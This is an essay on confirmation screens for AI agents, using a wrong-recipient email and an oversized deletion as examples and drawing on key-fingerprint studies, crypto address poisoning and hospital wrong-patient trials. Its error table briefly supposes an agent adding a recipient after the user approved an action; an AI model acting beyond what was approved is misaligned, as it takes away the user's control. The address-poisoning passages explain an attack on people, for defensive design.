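# Confirmation interfaces that show the exact target before an AI agent acts

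## What a yes/no prompt leaves unchecked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software, for example to send email, edit files or change database records. People instruct it in ordinary language, which seldom identifies things exactly. "Dana" may fit several people in an address book, and "the old test customers" has to be turned into a list of specific customers before anyone can delete them. A confirmation interface is a screen or message that appears after the target is chosen, shows the user something about the coming action, and holds the action back until the user approves it. These interfaces vary greatly in how much they show. The plainest version, the yes/no prompt, names the action, perhaps adds a person's name, and offers two buttons.

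Suppose someone at a small software company tells an AI agent, "Email the revised contract to Dana and remove the old test customers." The address book lists two people named Dana Lee. The user means the one at Northgate, a client, but the other works for an unrelated firm, Larkfield. The customer database contains about 40 dummy entries from an old round of testing. To find them, the agent searches every field for "test" and gets 1,204 matches, because the search also picks up notes such as "sent latest price list", where "latest" contains "test".

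### From words to an action

Several steps come between a user's request and any damage. The agent first does a lookup, searching a directory or database for whatever fits the user's description. From the results it chooses a target, the particular person, account, record, file or machine that the action will affect. It then issues a tool call, a structured instruction to another program, and that program carries out the action, such as sending a message or deleting rows.

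Resolution is the step in which a system looks up a description such as "Dana" and chooses one target for it. The binding is the resulting link between the user's words and the chosen target. A display name is a human-readable label, like "Dana Lee", which several targets may share and which its owner can often change. An identifier is a value that picks out one target within a system, such as a full email address (dana.lee@northgate.example), an account number, or a database ID.

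People use display names, but tool calls need identifiers. A prompt for a simulated customer-service agent in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) shows the usual form of a call, a tool name plus an object that holds the arguments. The prompt also tells the model not to invent identifiers and to copy values exactly when the goal or the dialogue supplies them. This is a sensible rule against made-up addresses, but it doesn't keep the contract from going to the wrong Dana, because both Danas' addresses are real and the user's sentence contains neither.

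Research on agent failures already covers this problem. The grading instructions in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) describe a case almost identical to Dana's, in which an agent finds several contacts that match the recipient's name, assumes one is right, and goes ahead without asking. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for classifying and handling agents' failures, includes the category "context ambiguity" for cases where the goal is clear but the object is not. Its example is a user who says "click this button" on a page with several buttons.

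Stopping whenever a lookup returns more than one match prevents some of these errors. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a system that updates a client record only once it has a unique match, to eliminate "silent wrong-entity selection". This rule works for two Danas in one address book, but a unique match may still be the wrong one. If the address book had contained only the Dana at Larkfield, the search would have returned one result and the contract would have gone to her. The rule also doesn't help with the deletion, where the user wants many records and the software has no basis for flagging a count of 1,204 but not a count of 40.

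*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tests the software that surrounds a model and executes its calls. For ambiguous requests, it gives 0.40 of the score for changing nothing until the ambiguity is resolved, 0.25 for asking the user or safely deferring, 0.20 for keeping read-only inspection within the assigned tools, and 0.15 for the ambiguity causing no other violation. Under this scoring, looking things up is harmless as long as the agent stays within those tools. Choosing the wrong target starts to do harm when the agent makes a call that changes something, so a confirmation belongs just before that call.

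### A question made of the user's own words

Suppose a user asks for an email to Dana, the agent picks the wrong Dana, and the interface shows "Send this email to Dana?" The user says yes because the prompt matches the request. The prompt would be the same if the agent had picked the right Dana, so the user's answer cannot distinguish the two cases. Showing the full display name does not help, because both people are named Dana Lee. "Remove the old test customers?" has the same defect because it repeats the wording of the request and omits the number of customers, 1,204.

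Software can reliably enforce approval without showing the approver the action's target. The system in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* puts riskier actions into a list of pending confirmations and runs them only after explicit approval, so a badly designed interface cannot skip that step. Each pending item carries an action identifier, a name and a reference to the call. Whether the person sees which client the call will change depends on what the interface fetches through that reference.

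Confirmation prompts in older software often gave users little to check. A 2012 blog post, *Are you sure*, complains that the publishing program Textpattern showed the same bare question for approving a comment, deleting it, marking it as spam and banning the commenter. Older versions of Windows described only one of the two files when asking whether to replace one with the other.

### Norman's deleted file

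Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, discussed such errors in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, a 1983 article in *Communications of the ACM* about slips, cases in which the user's intention was proper but the result did not match it. He makes his argument about confirmations with a joke in the 2013 edition of *The Design of Everyday Things*. A person tells the computer to delete "my most important file". The computer shows that name and asks for confirmation, then asks whether the person is certain, and the person says yes both times. The computer then announces that it has deleted "My most favorite file", and the person replies, "Oh. Damn."

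Norman says the confirmation fails because it comes straight after the request, when people are usually certain that they want the action done, and because they tend to "focus upon the action rather than the object". He would rather have a prominent display of both the action and the object, perhaps with the choices "cancel" and "do it".

In Norman's joke as printed, the confirmation shows the file the person named, but the computer deletes a different one, so even someone who studied every word would have said yes. This is a separate fault from the inattention he diagnoses, and larger type fixes only inattention. For his remedy to help with the contract, the interface has to display the chosen target, using the same value that goes into the tool call.

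Norman's second example is closer to the agent's case. He has many windows open, finishes with some temporary notes and decides to close them without saving. But the computer applies "close" to the active window, which is a different one. A dialog appears, and because he expected one, he confirms without reading it and loses the wrong document. When he instead hits the close-window shortcut by accident while trying to type a capital W, the same dialog surprises him and he cancels. On his account, a confirmation protects people who did not expect to see it.

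When an agent picks the wrong Dana, the error combines the difficult parts of these two cases. The user's intention was proper but the result does not match it, which is the 1983 definition of a slip. Yet the user has just asked for an email to Dana, so expects the prompt. Norman supports his argument with examples and reasoning, not counts, and his users operate the controls themselves. An agent's user does less of the work and may never have looked at the address book, so the argument should, if anything, apply more strongly.

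### Seven ways to go wrong

The wrong Dana and the oversized deletion are two of seven errors that a confirmation might have to stop.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example | Can a yes/no prompt catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The system picks a different target that fits the same description | The contract goes to the Dana Lee at Larkfield | Only if the display names differ and the prompt prints the chosen one |
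| Mismatched identifier | The name shown is right, but the identifier behind it belongs to someone else | The entry for Dana Lee of Northgate holds a stranger's address | No |
| Wrong scope | The action covers records the user did not mean to include | The deletion takes 1,204 customers where the user expects about 40 | No |
| Wrong environment | The name is right but lies in the wrong account, database or deployment | The agent clears test customers from the European database; the user meant the American one | No |
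| Changed action | What runs differs from what the user approved | After the click, the agent adds a second recipient | No |
| Wrong content | The target is right, but what the system sends or writes to it is not | Dana at Northgate receives last month's contract | No |
| Mistaken request | The system does what the user asked, and the user asked for the wrong thing | The user meant Dan and typed Dana | Sometimes |

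The yes/no prompt is useful for the kind of error in the last row. If the user typed "Dana" and meant "Dan", a prompt that repeats the user's words shows the mistake. It may help less if the user was mistaken about the facts, for example by believing that nobody needs the test customers when the accounts department does, because that user expects the prompt and has already made the decision. A yes/no prompt can also stop an agent that has picked the wrong kind of action, such as a deletion when the user asked for an email, because the action is the one thing the prompt reliably names.

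### Counting what gets through

Suppose an agent proposes N actions, a share e of them are wrong, and a check stops a share d of the wrong ones (its catch rate). Then N × e × (1 − d) wrong actions go through. A comparison of designs weighs this number against the time people spend on prompts, which is the seconds per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts, and the number of correct actions they refuse.

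The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agents attempt 10,000 actions a month, and 200 of them (2 percent) have the wrong target. Each action triggers a plain yes/no prompt that takes 3 seconds to answer. People refuse 0.5 percent of prompts for reasons unrelated to the target, such as a change of mind or a stray click. Wrong actions look just like right ones in the prompt, so people refuse them at the same rate, and d is 0.005. The prompt therefore stops 1 wrong action, lets 199 through and blocks 49 correct ones, and answering it takes people 8 hours and 20 minutes a month.

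Suppose the same people instead see a prompt that shows the full address or the number of records. They take 8 seconds to answer each one, catch half the wrong actions and refuse 1 percent of the correct ones. Then 100 wrong actions go through, people refuse 98 correct ones, and the month's prompts take a little over 22 hours. The extra 14 hours or so stop 99 more errors, at just over eight minutes each. That is worth the time for contracts that might reach the wrong firm, but probably not for calendar entries.

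The formula counts actions but ignores how bad they are, so losing 1,204 customers counts the same as one stray email. Multiplying by the average loss per wrong action fixes this. Undo reduces that loss and leaves d unchanged. Norman and MIT's *Reading 4* (2017), a course text on interface design, both put great weight on undo. *Reading 4* calls it a far better solution than confirmation in general, but allows that operations that are very hard to reverse may deserve a prompt. A deletion can go to a trash folder first, but an email to Larkfield generally cannot be recalled. Microsoft's guidance on confirmations lists data loss, financial loss and privacy among the things at stake, which covers both the deletion and the email.

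A single catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that showing the full address stops 80 percent of wrong-record errors and no others. If 100 of the 200 wrong actions are of that type, d is 0.4. If only 20 are, d is 0.08. A catch rate measured in a hospital or a bank therefore applies to an agent only for the same type of error, and even then the people and the prompts differ.

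The value of d can also vary for the same screen. For practiced decisions, the MIT text gives a rule that reaction time rises linearly with the logarithm of the odds of being right, so a constant amount of extra time can double the odds. If this rule applied to confirmation prompts, that extra time would raise a catch rate of one half to two thirds, and the same amount again would raise it to four fifths. The rule describes quick, skilled choices, and extending it to reading addresses is a guess. Extra time also doesn't help when the prompt omits the fact the user needs to spot the error.

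Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt when they see it often and it is nearly always harmless. With enough repetition, they click "OK" out of routine without reading what the prompt shows.

In the MIT text's deletion example, expert users learn "Delete, then OK" as a single procedure, after which the dialog slows them down and prevents nothing. Making the warning more conspicuous doesn't solve this, according to an article in the web-design magazine A List Apart, because people will habituate to any message they can dismiss by habit. The article describes re-entry as the usual next idea and gives the example of the game Guild Wars, where players must type a character's name before deleting it.

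As agents improve, people have less reason to read the prompts. In the 8-second example, if e falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, only 20 of the 10,000 actions are wrong. If people also grow careless and d drops from 0.5 to 0.2, 16 errors go through instead of 100. This large improvement comes entirely from the agent. The prompts still take 22 hours a month, but they now stop four errors instead of 100. The values of d are invented, like the other inputs, and real ones have to come from watching people approve agents' actions.

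## Showing full addresses and IDs instead of display names

A yes/no prompt fails to distinguish the two Danas because it leaves out the email address, which determines who receives the contract. The most direct fix is to show the address. The prompt then looks different depending on whether the agent picked the Dana Lee at Larkfield or the one at Northgate, so the user can notice a wrong choice and reject it.

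The software builds the confirmation prompt from the pending tool call, reading the identifier from the same field the mail program will use. It doesn't ask the language model for a description, because the model can write "Dana at Northgate" in a summary while the call contains an address at Larkfield. The prompt shows the full identifier beside the display name, along with details that distinguish the target from similar ones, such as a person's department, the date of last contact, or whether a database is the European or the American one.

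The confirmation should show attributes that distinguish the possible targets. If two people named Dana Lee both work at Northgate, the user can tell them apart by their departments, "legal" and "facilities", but not by the company's name. A program can find the useful attributes by comparing the records that the lookup returned and keeping the fields that differ. When the lookup returns a single record, the program needs a default for each kind of target, perhaps the domain for people and the environment for databases.

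### The two Danas in three versions

Suppose the agent has picked the wrong Dana. The table shows three prompts it might put in front of the user.

| Version | What the user sees | What the user must know in order to object |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Send "Revised contract" to Dana Lee? | No knowledge helps, because the prompt is the same for both Danas |
| Name with address | Send "Revised contract" to Dana Lee, dana.lee@larkfield.example? | That the client's Dana works at Northgate |
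| Name, address and other match | The same, plus: Also found Dana Lee, dana.lee@northgate.example, you last wrote 3 days ago | Which of the two people is the client |

When the prompt shows the full address, a user who remembers that Dana works at Northgate can catch the error. But the user has to remember this without help, and someone who deals with both firms may read "larkfield", find it familiar and click. Listing the other match removes most of the need to rely on memory, because it shows the user that a second Dana exists and puts the right address next to the wrong one.

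The extra line takes a second or two to read, and the interface needs to show it only when the lookup has found another candidate. This approach is less strict than the unique-match rule in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, because the agent makes its best guess and proceeds to the confirmation prompt, where the user can see that it was a guess.

### Unique and recognisable

Identifiers are unique by definition, but a value is recognisable only if the reader already knows something that a wrong value would contradict. Designers sometimes treat uniqueness and recognisability as the same property, though a value can easily have one without the other.

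| What the prompt shows | Unique? | Recognisable? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Lee | No | Yes |
| Dana at Northgate, legal department | Usually | Yes |
| dana.lee@northgate.example | Yes | Yes, to anyone who knows the firm |
| dana.lee2@northgate.example | Yes | Only the firm; the "2" means nothing to most people |
| 9c41e07b5d2f4a8896b3d1170ce25fa4 | Yes | No |

The last row is a 32-character hexadecimal ID, written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Databases often give records IDs of this kind. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the ID identifies exactly which record the agent will delete. But a user can't tell from it whether the record is an old test customer. A user who saw "Hartley Motors, last order yesterday" would stop the deletion immediately, even though that description is much less exact.

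For wrong-record errors, the catch rate d is roughly k × a, where k is the chance that the reader knows something the displayed details contradict and a is the chance that the reader looks closely enough to notice. With invented values, a client's email domain might have a k of 0.9 and an a of 0.6, for a catch rate of 0.54. A random ID might have a k of 0.02, because now and then someone has the right one written down. Larger type and better spacing raise a, but even with perfect attention, the random ID's catch rate would be at most 0.02. Improving that prompt requires adding details the reader knows, which raises k.

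### How well people compare long strings

Several experiments on encrypted messaging come close to measuring the ability to compare strings on its own, because they give every reader a correct copy to compare against. The strings are key fingerprints, which software computes from a person's cryptographic key. If the fingerprint on a user's phone matches the one the other person handed over, nobody has substituted a different key.

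In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (2016), Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues showed 1,047 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, a picture of a business card next to a phone. Each displayed a code called a key fingerprint, and the participant clicked "Match" or "Doesn't Match". Everyone made 40 scored comparisons, ten in each of four kinds of format, and the codes differed in one of each ten. The researchers assumed that an attacker had enough computing power to control 80 of the fingerprint's 112 bits and would use it to match the parts people check. The false code therefore kept the first 24 bits, the last 24 bits and half of those in between. In hexadecimal, about eight of the 28 characters were wrong, all in the middle.

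The researchers dropped 46 people who failed attention checks and analysed the other 1,001.

| Format | Missed attacks | Miss rate | Mean time per comparison | Matching codes called different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 50 of 479 | 10.4% | 11.2 s | 0.5% |
| 14 words from the PGP list | 39 of 444 | 8.8% | 13.0 s | 0.5% |
| Base32 (letters and digits, 32 symbols) | 38 of 447 | 8.5% | 10.2 s | 2.6% |
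| Decimal digits | 59 of 931 | 6.3% | 10.6 s | 0.3% |
| About 9 words from the larger Peerio list | 28 of 487 | 5.7% | 8.7 s | 0.4% |
| Generated sentences | 28 of 936 | 3.0% | 12.3 s | 1.5% |

The sentences are grammatical but meaningless, such as "Your line works for this kind power cruelly." Their advantage over hexadecimal is large and clearly significant. The advantages of decimal digits and Peerio words over hexadecimal are barely significant (p = 0.048 for each, after correction for multiple tests), and the difference between sentences and Peerio words is not significant.

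In a separate experiment with 400 people, the researchers split hexadecimal codes into chunks of two to eight characters, or left them unbroken, and found no significant effect on misses. Groups of three and four were the fastest to read. A designer who has to display a hexadecimal ID may as well use groups of four, but shouldn't expect users to catch more errors as a result.

Some software draws a coloured pattern from an ID, which could be an alternative to showing the ID itself. Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017), in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, tested eight formats against an attacker who supplies a fingerprint similar but not identical to the right one. According to the summary in *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021), the visual formats varied in performance, so a picture may help or hurt depending on its type.

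Presumably, people also compare short strings faster and with fewer mistakes than long ones. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* set out to test this because apparently nobody had. In one case it describes, pairing two smart-home devices over a short range with single-use keys, four digits may be enough. Much of an agent's work inside a company is closer to that case than to encrypted messaging. No attacker is choosing the customer numbers, so a six-digit number that is unique within the database can replace a 32-character one on the screen, as long as the interface also names the database.

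These miss rates don't transfer directly to agents. Dechand and colleagues told participants that a mismatch could mean an eavesdropper, and one in ten scored comparisons was a mismatch. In a pilot, people who saw more frequent attacks detected more of them. An agent that picks the wrong target once in fifty actions, or once in five hundred, gives its user far less reason to stay alert. The experiment also didn't test whether people make the comparison at all outside a study. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* cites a test of the messaging app Signal in which 21 of 28 computer science students could not successfully verify the other person's key.

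Agents' errors are easier to see in one respect, because when an agent simply picks the wrong record, its ID usually differs from the right one throughout. The attention checks in the experiment were similar, with every bit changed, and only the 46 excluded participants, about 4 percent, got them wrong. Most people who have the right ID and check against it would therefore catch an ordinary wrong-record error.

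Users of agents seldom have the correct ID at hand. If the software can access it, for instance because the user pasted it into the request, the software should compare the two strings itself, since an exact comparison rejects partial matches. People then only need to check the target against something on paper or in their memory, and a recognisable detail helps them do that far more than a long string.

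### What shortened identifiers hide

Many interfaces shorten identifiers to fit the screen. This has caused problems in cryptocurrency wallets, the programs people use to hold and send digital money. An address on Ethereum, one of the large payment networks, has 40 hexadecimal characters. Wallets commonly show only the first few and last few, and *There Will Be Spam* (2026) notes that users often identify an address by those characters alone.

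Address poisoning exploits the habit of checking only the beginning and end of an address. An attacker sees in the public payment record that a victim has paid some address, then generates random addresses until one has the same beginning and end. The attacker sends the victim a tiny or worthless transfer from this look-alike address, which puts it in the victim's payment history. The next time the victim wants to pay the same person, they may copy the wrong address from the history and send the money to the attacker. Nobody can reverse the payment.

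*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found 270 million poisoning attempts against 17 million accounts between July 2022 and June 2024 on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, which use the same address format. Of these, 6,633 succeeded, taking at least $83.8 million in total, or about $12,600 each. Roughly one attempt in 40,000 worked, which is enough for attackers because an attempt costs only about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on Binance Smart Chain. An earlier count, *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (2024), confirmed losses of about $90 million. Bitcoin has the same problem on a smaller scale. The blog post *Bitcoin Address Poisoning Attacks* describes a scan that found just under 48,000 suspicious transactions in which the sending and receiving addresses shared their first four and last four characters.

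Generating a lookalike address takes little computation because each hexadecimal character has only 16 possible values. Matching d characters of a particular address takes about 16^d tries on average, so matching four at each end takes about 16^8, or 4.3 billion. Tsuchiya and colleagues measured a rate of 516 million addresses a second on a single graphics card, at which the search would take about eight seconds. Their fastest code without a graphics card would take about two and a half hours.

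Showing six characters at each end instead of four multiplies the computation needed to make a look-alike address by 65,536, which increases the time from eight seconds to about six days. That helps against a casual thief. But an attacker with a million addresses to imitate needs only a millionth as many tries to match one of them, and attackers seem to adjust to what people can see. Most wallets used to show three to five characters at each end, while websites for looking up payments showed six or seven. The largest group that Tsuchiya and colleagues identified made unusually many look-alikes that matched at least seven characters at the start and six at the end, and the researchers conjecture that it had those websites in mind. Its closest imitation shared 20 of the 40 characters. The researchers estimate the group's computing cost at no more than $1.7 million and its profit at about $4.1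 million.

Public payment records don't show what was on a victim's screen, so it is hard to tell how closely victims looked at the addresses, if they looked at all. Across the whole data set, closer look-alikes did not have a clearly higher success rate. But in 79 percent of the successful attacks on Ethereum, several look-alikes targeted the same victim, and the closest ones succeeded disproportionately often. This suggests that some victims did examine the address, at least a little.

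Tsuchiya and colleagues recommend that wallets show more of the address, but they did not test this on users. The fingerprint experiment gives a rough idea of how much it could help. If two addresses match in every character shown, users cannot tell them apart, so the miss rate is 100 percent. In the experiment, people who saw a full 28-character string beside a correct copy missed about 10 percent of forgeries that matched at both ends. People choosing an address from their payment history would probably miss more, because they have no trusted copy beside it.

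### What current wallets do about it

Wallet makers have had several years to respond to address poisoning. In *Ethereum Crypto Wallets under Address Poisoning*, Guan and Li (2025) tested 53 popular wallets by running the attack on their own accounts. They generated a little over 200,000 addresses to find two with the same first four and last four characters. Both are usually shortened to 0x46F0…0Dd9, but the full addresses differ from the fifth character on. The researchers paid a third account from both addresses, then opened that account in each wallet and looked at its transaction history.

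Seventeen wallets showed no transfers at all, mostly because of technical faults. The other 36 all shortened the addresses and displayed at least one kind of fake transfer. Guan and Li then started one payment to the impostor address and another to a well-known phishing address that a public website had already flagged. Forty-two of the 53 wallets gave no warning for either. Three displayed a clear alert, but only for the flagged address. Only nine wallets displayed a notice for the new impostor address, which was that the recipient was unknown, and four of these made the user click to confirm.

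Muzammil, Shah and Nikiforakis (2026) conclude from this result that none of the 53 meaningfully defends its users. That is a little harsh on the nine, because whether the user has paid an address before is the kind of attribute that separates a look-alike from the real address, and checking it requires no list of known criminals. *No Wallet for Old Tricks* goes further, with checks inside the MetaMask wallet based on the user's own past activity. Both studies examine what the software does, and neither measures whether people heed the notice.

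Address poisoning also shows how such an attribute can mislead. In one variant, the attacker exploits a rule that lets anyone record a transfer of zero from somebody else's account, so the history shows the victim paying the attacker's lookalike address. A "previously paid" label that counted these transfers would make that address look trustworthy. Email has a milder form of the same weakness. If an agent's prompt shows "last contact: yesterday" and counts incoming mail, a stranger can make that line appear by writing to the user first. The date should count only messages that the user sent.

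Most of an agent's mistakes involve no attacker, and in those cases a shortened random ID is fairly reliable because two random IDs seldom share both ends. Even so, by the formula Tsuchiya and colleagues use for chance matches, a table of 100,000 records with random hexadecimal IDs has about a 69 percent chance of containing at least one pair with the same first four and last four characters. Shortening is much riskier for names that people invent. Two databases called customers-eu-production and customers-us-production both become "cust…tion", which hides the only two letters that differ. An email address that runs off the edge of a phone screen loses its domain, which is usually the part the user would have recognised. Wrapping the text onto a second line avoids both problems.

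Even a complete and correct identifier can match more than one target. The same Ethereum address works on Binance Smart Chain, where Tsuchiya and colleagues found attackers reusing nearly 17,000 of their look-alike addresses. *Lost in Blockchain Address Misuse*, a study of the risks of using addresses across platforms, links losses of more than $574.8 million to the high-risk cases it found on those two networks. Similarly, record 4417 exists in both the European and American copies of the customer database, so an interface has to show the environment beside "4417" to identify the target.

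### The case for keeping the name

The argument for display names is reasonable because people know their contacts by name and can read a name at a glance. Someone who typed "Dana" and meant "Dan" will probably notice the mistake sooner if the screen shows "Dana Lee" than if it shows "dlee@northgate.example". The fingerprint study offers some indirect support, since participants rated words and sentences as easier to compare than hexadecimal, and the Peerio words were also the fastest format.

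Replacing identifiers entirely with names, however, brings back the risk that a name leads to the wrong target. Tsuchiya and colleagues discuss services that map a readable name to a cryptocurrency address, much as a web address stands for a numerical one. They expect such services to reduce copying mistakes, but they also expect impostors to register misspelled names, thieves to take over expired names, and some names to collide.

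A prompt has room for both the name and the address. "Dana Lee, dana.lee@larkfield.example" lets users read the name quickly and check the address. Layout probably determines whether they check it. If the name is large and black and the address small and grey, many users will read the name, feel sure and click without checking the address. It seems sensible to give most emphasis to the part that distinguishes the candidates, which for the two Danas is the word after the @ sign. None of the studies above measured this for agents, so it remains a guess.

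### Which errors this catches

Showing full addresses and IDs mainly helps users catch wrong-record errors, though how much it helps depends on k and a. It also exposes mismatched identifiers when the identifier is readable. For example, if the entry for Dana Lee of Northgate holds a stranger's address, that address appears on the screen. Users are unlikely to notice a mismatched bank account number, which is why banks automatically check the payee's name. Wrong-environment errors become visible if the prompt shows the environment. Users sometimes notice that their request was mistaken when the extra details jog their memory.

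Full identifiers do little to prevent the other errors. A list of 1,204 customer IDs is a poor way to show someone that a deletion is too large. Showing the recipient's full address doesn't reveal whether the attached contract is last month's. An accurate prompt also gives no protection if the agent changes the call after the user approves it, unless the software ties the approval to the exact call.

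A prompt can list only the other matches that the agent's lookup returned. Suppose the agent searched a shared address book that contains the Larkfield Dana, while the Northgate Dana, whom the user means, is only in the user's phone. The line for other matches is then empty, and the user may take this to mean that there is only one Dana. The prompt still shows the address, but the user has to notice without help that it belongs to the wrong firm.

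## Making the user enter the target's details

A user can click "Send" without reading the address, even when the confirmation prompt shows it in full. Re-entry prevents this by blocking the action until the user types or selects some of the target's details and the software confirms that they match.

The user can copy the details from the screen or recall them from memory. Suppose the agent has again picked the Dana Lee at Larkfield. A copying prompt shows her address in the instruction "To send, type dana.lee@larkfield.example." A recall question, such as "Which company does Dana work for?", appears with the address hidden.

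A user who copies the address will always match it, even if the agent picked the wrong Dana, because the software is comparing the chosen target with itself. If the user is instead asked to recall the client's company, they type "Northgate". The software finds "Larkfield" in the record behind the pending call and blocks the email, even if the user never noticed anything odd. Checking that the agent chose the right person requires one fact from the user and one from the system, so copying an address the system supplied can't do it.

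Copying still helps because it makes the user look closely, which raises a in the formula k × a but does not change k. Someone who has to type "larkfield" letter by letter may well stop and wonder whether it is the right target.

A recall question works only if the answer differs between the candidates. Asking for Dana's initials would not help, because both women are D.L. The user also has to know the answer, and the rest of the screen must not show it. A question that meets these conditions still blocks some correct actions, for example when the user types "Northgate Ltd" and the record has "Northgate". Letting the user select from a short list of companies avoids this. It also discourages careless clicking, because with two companies in random order, a user who clicks without thinking blocks half of the correct emails.

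### Counting wrong-patient orders

The best measurements of re-entry come from hospitals, where clinicians order drugs, tests and scans on a computer and sometimes order them for the wrong patient. Staff report few of these errors. The *Measure Worksheet* of the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of health-care quality, cites a 2003 analysis of voluntary reports that found an average of nine wrong-patient orders per institution over seven months.

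Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) counted wrong-patient orders from the ordering system's records in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*. Their retract-and-reorder measure detects cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and within the next 10 minutes places the same order for a different patient. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. A quickly cancelled order is probably a mistake, and whatever changed in the new order shows what the mistake was.

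To test the measure, the researchers telephoned clinicians soon after the events. Of 223 events, 170 were wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value of 76.2 percent. Later studies elsewhere found values up to 81.2 percent. The measure found 5,246 events in four hospitals' records for 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page on the group's research, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders, with one clinician in six placing an order on the wrong patient that year.

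The measure counts only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves within minutes. A National Quality Forum reviewer objected that its link to the errors that reach patients is unclear. Researchers usually reply that near misses and harmful errors have the same causes, so a fall in one should mean a fall in the other. That is plausible for a slip of the mouse, but less convincing for an error nobody would have noticed, since a person who doesn't notice after ordering that they chose the wrong patient may not notice it in a dialog either.

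### The randomised trial

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three arms and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. Clinicians in the control arm ordered as usual. In the second arm, an alert displayed the patient's name, sex and age when the clinician opened the order screen, and the clinician could dismiss it with one click. In the third arm, the order screen stayed closed until the clinician entered the patient's initials, sex and age.

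Compared with the control arm, the one-click alert cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent (odds ratio 0.84, 95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entry cut them by 41 percent (0.60, interval 0.50 to 0.71). The rounded ratio gives 40 percent, but Columbia University and later papers use 41. Because these events are so rare, odds and rates are nearly the same. The two intervals don't quite overlap, so typing probably does work better than clicking.

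Both designs may have prevented a larger share of genuine errors than of all events. About 24 percent of the events were false alarms rather than wrong-patient orders, and neither design had any obvious way to prevent those. If the number of false alarms stayed constant, the 41 percent fall came entirely from the other 76 percent of events, so re-entry would have prevented about 54 percent of the genuine errors and the alert about 21 percent. This assumes that false alarms made up the same share of events in the trial as in the telephone interviews.

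Even 54 percent is much less than the question should achieve if clinicians answer it from memory. Suppose, for illustration, that patients' ages are spread evenly over 60 years, half are women, and 200 pairs of initials are equally common. A wrong patient would match the intended one on all three details about once in 24,000 times. If every clinician had typed the details of the patient they had in mind, the software would have blocked nearly every wrong-patient session.

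Clinicians must therefore often have done something else, perhaps reading the answers off the chart. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, note that clinicians mainly use the banner at the top of the record to check who the patient is. Anyone who copies from the banner of the wrong chart will pass the check. Many clinicians also won't know a patient's exact age, which makes them more likely to copy it. Some errors may begin after the check, for instance when a clinician answers a colleague's question in the middle of a session and returns to the wrong chart.

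The trial did not measure typing from memory and typing from the screen separately, so its results can't show how much of the benefit came from each. Most computer systems that ask for re-entry will also get a mixture of both unless they hide the details the user has to type.

### Hospital studies without random assignment

Several other groups used the same measure to evaluate similar ideas, but without randomly assigning anybody.

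Green, Hripcsak and colleagues studied five emergency departments in New York for *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015). At the start of each ordering session, a dialog showed the patient's full name, birth date and record number, and clinicians could not close it for 2.5 seconds. They then confirmed the patient's identity without typing any of these details. The researchers compared error rates before and after the change, using hospital inpatients as a parallel control to account for any general improvement across the hospital.

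*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a smaller project in which clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. It lasted eight weeks and had no control group. The counts were small, roughly six events a week before the change and four after.

Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied an approach that doesn't interrupt the user. Registration staff in a Boston emergency department photographed patients on arrival, and the photograph appeared in the banner of the patient's record. The researchers compared 596,346 orders placed with a photograph displayed to 1,962,400 placed without one. Rzewnicki and colleagues ran a similar study of 3.4 million ordering sessions in a group of children's hospitals.

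| What the clinician had to do | Evidence | Change in retract-and-reorder events | Time per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss an alert with name, sex and age | Randomised | 16% lower odds | One click |
| Enter initials, sex and age | Randomised | 41% lower odds | 6.6 s |
| Wait 2.5 s, then confirm name, birth date and record number | Before-after, with parallel control | 30% fewer at once; 24.8% fewer after two years | 4.2 s |
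| Enter initials and birth year | Before-after, no control | 35% fewer | 6.2 s at first, 4.0 s with practice |
| Nothing (photograph in banner, emergency department) | Observational | 43% lower odds, adjusted | None |
| Nothing (photograph in banner, children's hospitals) | Observational | 40% lower odds, adjusted | None |

The two-year figure from Green and colleagues is the most useful number in the table after the trial's own, because the effect could easily have vanished as people got used to the dialog. The effect shrank by about a sixth. People spent an average of 4.2 seconds on the dialog, well beyond the compulsory 2.5, and 4.9 seconds when they reported that they had the wrong patient.

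Patients with photographs differed from those without, so the last two rows don't show that a photograph works as well as typing with no extra effort. In Boston, the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, and clinicians also made fewer wrong-patient errors with these patients. Adjusting for this and other differences changed the estimated reduction in errors from 28 percent to 43 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment.

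The results from the children's hospitals are another reason for caution. The overall rate fell 24 percent, from 31.9 to 24.3 events per 100,000 sessions, after the hospitals introduced photographs everywhere. But only 16.7 percent of all sessions in the study had a photograph. Even if all of those sessions took place in the final 16 of the study's 30 months, photographs covered about a third of sessions in that period, and a 40 percent reduction in that third would lower the overall rate by about 13 percent. Something else probably contributed to the rest of the drop, or part of it was chance.

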